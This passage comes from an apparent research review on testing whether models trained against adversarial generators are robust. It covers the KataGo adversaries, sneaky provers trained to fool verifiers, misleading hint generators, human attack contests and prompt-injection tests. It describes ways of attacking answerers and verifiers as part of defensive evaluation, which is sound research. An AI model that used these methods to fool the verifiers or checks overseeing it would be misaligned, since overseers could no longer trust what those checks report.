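Each test also needs clean runs and a validity check, or broken questions and ordinary mistakes will count as successful attacks.

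Testing the answerer against earlier generators is easiest but gives the weakest evidence of robustness. After KataGo's developer added positions from a known attack to its training, KataGo never lost to the adversary that had used the attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new version, and the adversary's win rate rose to 92%. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence, and the adversary only slightly changed its strategy.

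### Training new generators

After the nine rounds of training, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Tseng and colleagues then froze KataGo and trained a new adversary against it, starting from an early adversary that had never played the hardened versions. Training the new adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps of search per move, well above the 64 KataGo needs for superhuman play. With 4,096 steps, KataGo lost only 4% of games to the same adversary, so the training had helped.

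The result also depended on the adversary's access to KataGo's network, which it normally used to predict replies. Without any search of its own, the adversary won only 13% of games. Reports of robustness tests for question-answering systems should likewise specify whether the generator can try drafts on the answerer, and how many.

If a new generator finds no successful attacks, that is weak evidence of robustness unless its training works. Against a robust answerer, most groups of attacks earn identical rewards, so the new generator may fail for lack of a training signal. The designer should first run the same training against the original answerer and confirm that it succeeds there. Training several generators from different starting points and saving their attacks throughout training would also help, since Tava's results suggest that each generator may narrow to a few kinds of attack.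 In the Go study, an adversary that started from an early copy found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Most of the others found variations on a known attack.

### The attack tests on trained verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues ran the most relevant test for a trained answerer. To remove the effect of the weights that the sneaky and helpful provers shared, they trained new provers that had only the sneaky role, using verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. Each attack used one of three rewards:

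- **SRC**, the reward used in the main training, which favours convincingness. The prover succeeded when 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's right ones from the same round.
- **CGC**, which puts wrongness first. The test for success was the same.
- **The verifier's score alone**. The prover succeeded when fewer than 20% of its solutions were right.

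The researchers counted the training steps each prover needed to succeed. This is a sensible measure because no one expects a small verifier to withstand unlimited training, and the number of steps shows how hard the verifier is to attack. A success rate after a fixed number of steps would not distinguish a verifier that fails at once from one that fails near the end.

The number of steps generally rose over the rounds for all three rewards, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. The verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute withstood all three rewards after round 0, but SRC and the score alone kept working against the verifier with 1/1,000 until round 4.

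For SRC and CGC, some of the rise in steps could come from the test for success. If the helpful prover's right solutions become more convincing in later rounds, the sneaky prover has to reach a higher score. But the score-alone test has a fixed threshold, and provers under that test also needed more steps, so the verifiers seem to have improved. The result for the larger verifier shows only that three kinds of attack failed within 8,000 steps. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to check a verifier against every possible sneaky prover. They recommend adding standard attacks from other research, including ones that use the verifier's weights.

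### Changing the kind of attack

Changing the reward matters because robustness to one kind of attack often doesn't carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training them to resist small wording changes did not reliably protect them against inserted content, or vice versa. For some ranking models, more training against one kind of attack was even associated with less robustness to the other.

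A good way to present such tests is a grid with a row for each way of training the answerer and a column for each attacker. *Active Attacks* (2025) does this for safety training. In its grid, models trained against most earlier attackers did poorly against attacks from the paper's new method, while models trained on the new attacks resisted several of the earlier attackers. Testing against a single attacker would have hidden this difference. But a grid that contains only attackers already used in training is just a larger version of the test with earlier generators.

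### Human attackers

In 2021, Bartolo and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four reading-comprehension models, without saying which, and asked for questions that would fool it. Participants earned $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each valid question that the model got wrong. Each wrote between 5 and 50 questions, and an expert checked every question that appeared to fool the model. Each model in the table had all the training data of the models above it.

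| Training data added | People | Questions | Fooled, average per person | Fooled, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 33 | 705 | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| Questions people wrote to fool models | 40 | 798 | 17.6% | 15.5% |
| 314,811 synthetic questions | 32 | 820 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 30 | 769 | 12.3% | 9.2% |

The main result is the average of each person's rate of fooling the model, so that a few prolific writers don't dominate it. If one person fools the model with 10 of 50 questions and another with none of 5, this average is 10%, while the rate across all 55 questions is 18%.

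The synthetic questions cut the average success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 8.8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in which questions people wrote. Each success also took longer. Dividing the average time per question by the success rate gives about 10 minutes per success against the model trained without synthetic data, and 28 minutes against the model trained with it. The model also improved on ordinary questions, where its F1 score rose from 90.2 to 94.3.

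People fooled the model trained with the most synthetic data more often than the one with less, although the two scored almost the same on hard questions written in advance. The gap in the last column is only about 1.8 standard errors, even treating every question as independent, so it may be chance. If it is real, it might mean that fixed test sets miss something.

The experiment needed only about 800 questions per model because the models still failed often. If an answerer gets 0.5% of questions wrong, 800 questions would produce about four errors. Detecting that this rate had halved, with 80% probability, would take about 9,400 questions per model.

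People are often the most effective attackers, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which ran a human attack competition with $20,000 in prizes. But the trained attacker in *GPT-Red* substantially outperformed human attackers on one set of prompt-injection tests. The paper warns that this doesn't make it better in general. People can still find weaknesses that the trained attacker's reward doesn't encourage it to look for.

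### Material that nobody designed to mislead

An answerer might resist invented hints but still be misled by an outdated web page or a student's honest mistake. Kirchner and colleagues tested something similar with wrong solutions from the helpful prover, which was trained to give correct ones. They sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem, took equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and checked whether the solution with the highest score was right. Later verifiers did better, but each verifier scored solutions from its own round's prover, so the solutions changed along with the verifier. Giving every verifier the same solutions would be a fairer test.

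Zhang and colleagues tested *Seirênes* on MATH-Perturb, a set of competition problems with changed numbers or structure. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 97.4% on the simpler changes and from 73.9% to 79.1% on the harder ones. These gains show that the model learned more than how to reject hints, but they are weak evidence of robustness because the model had also become better at mathematics in general. Zhang and colleagues don't report the drop in accuracy between each original problem and its changed version, which would measure robustness directly.

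### Was it the learning generator?

Even if an answerer passes all these tests, the learning generator may not be the cause. Extra training or a fixed set of hints might have worked just as well. *Seirênes* has the best published controls for both possibilities, at least for accuracy without hints.

Zhang and colleagues compared *Seirênes* with ordinary training over 40 hours, controlling for compute. *Seirênes* improved fastest on AIME 2025, finished with the highest score, and was still improving at the end. This is good evidence that the gain didn't come simply from more attempts, although AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

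Fixed hints, whether from the model itself or from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, also helped, but less than the learning generator. The next table shows how often, over 206 training steps, hints lowered the average success rate by more than a given number of percentage points.

| Hints | Over 3 points | Over 4 points | Over 5 points | Longest run of steps over 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the model itself | 36.4% | 18.0% | 6.3% | 1 |
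| Fixed, from Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1% | 11.2% | 2.4% | 1 |
| Learning generator | 55.8% | 34.5% | 19.4% | 11 |

The learning generator's advantage was largest for the biggest drops, but the median drop it caused was only between 3 and 4 points. Even in the first half of training, Gemini's hints did less damage than the model's own, so a stronger writer doesn't necessarily write more damaging hints.

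The hints' continued success in the long run also means that the answerer hadn't become fully robust to its own generator.

These experiments don't show that the learning generator made the answerer more robust than fixed hints would have. Showing that would have required running the models from the equal-compute and fixed-hint experiments on the same distracting-text test as *Seirênes* and the models trained on helpful hints.

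The transfer experiment tests the generator rather than the answerer. The small model's hints lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on all seven test sets, by between 0.6 points for Gemini on OlympiadBench and 12.9 points on IMO-Bench. But the experiment didn't compare these hints with ones from the untrained generator, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from training.

### Controls in published studies

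A convincing study would compare versions with equal compute, include a fixed-attack baseline, report clean accuracy and repeat the training several times. It would also include a run that changes only the generator's reward. The table shows which of these controls each of the four systems has.

| System | Equal compute | Fixed-attack baseline | Clean accuracy | Several training runs | Only the reward changed |
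|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seirênes* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prover–verifier game | For the verifier | No | Yes | No | Nearly |
| Critic-Discernment Game | Not between rounds | In part | Yes | No | No |
| Bartolo's synthetic questions | No | Yes | Yes | Six for test sets, one for the human test | Not applicable |

The Critic-Discernment Game has a partial fixed-attack baseline because its critic is untrained in the first round. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH500 was almost unchanged after that round (49.4% before and 49.0% after). It rose to 51.7% after the second round, which used a trained critic. This suggests the trained critic helped, but the second round also added data. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy rose to 57.6% in the first round and fell to 56.1% in the second. Wang and colleagues report that their gains are statistically significant, but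 they do not report how much the results vary across training runs.

Repeated runs take a lot of compute, but three are often too few. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two versions with three runs each has a standard error of 2.4 points. Detecting a true difference of 3 points with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each version, which is more practical with smaller models.

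The run that changes only the reward is the most important control for anyone choosing a reward. Such runs are rare for generators that write misleading material. Kirchner and colleagues come closest. They trained with three rewards, but used different stopping rules and didn't tune the verifier's data separately for CGC. The evidence is better for generators that write questions. *CompassPlay* compared its gradient reward with the solve-rate reward, and Wei and colleagues replaced their solve-rate reward with one for validity alone.

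One could run this control on a system like *Seirênes* by replacing the accuracy drop with another reward while keeping the models, hints per question and compute the same. A second control worth running would shuffle the rewards at random among the hints in each batch, so that the generator received updates of similar size but learned nothing about which hints worked. If the answerer still became just as robust, the reward's design would not explain the improvement.
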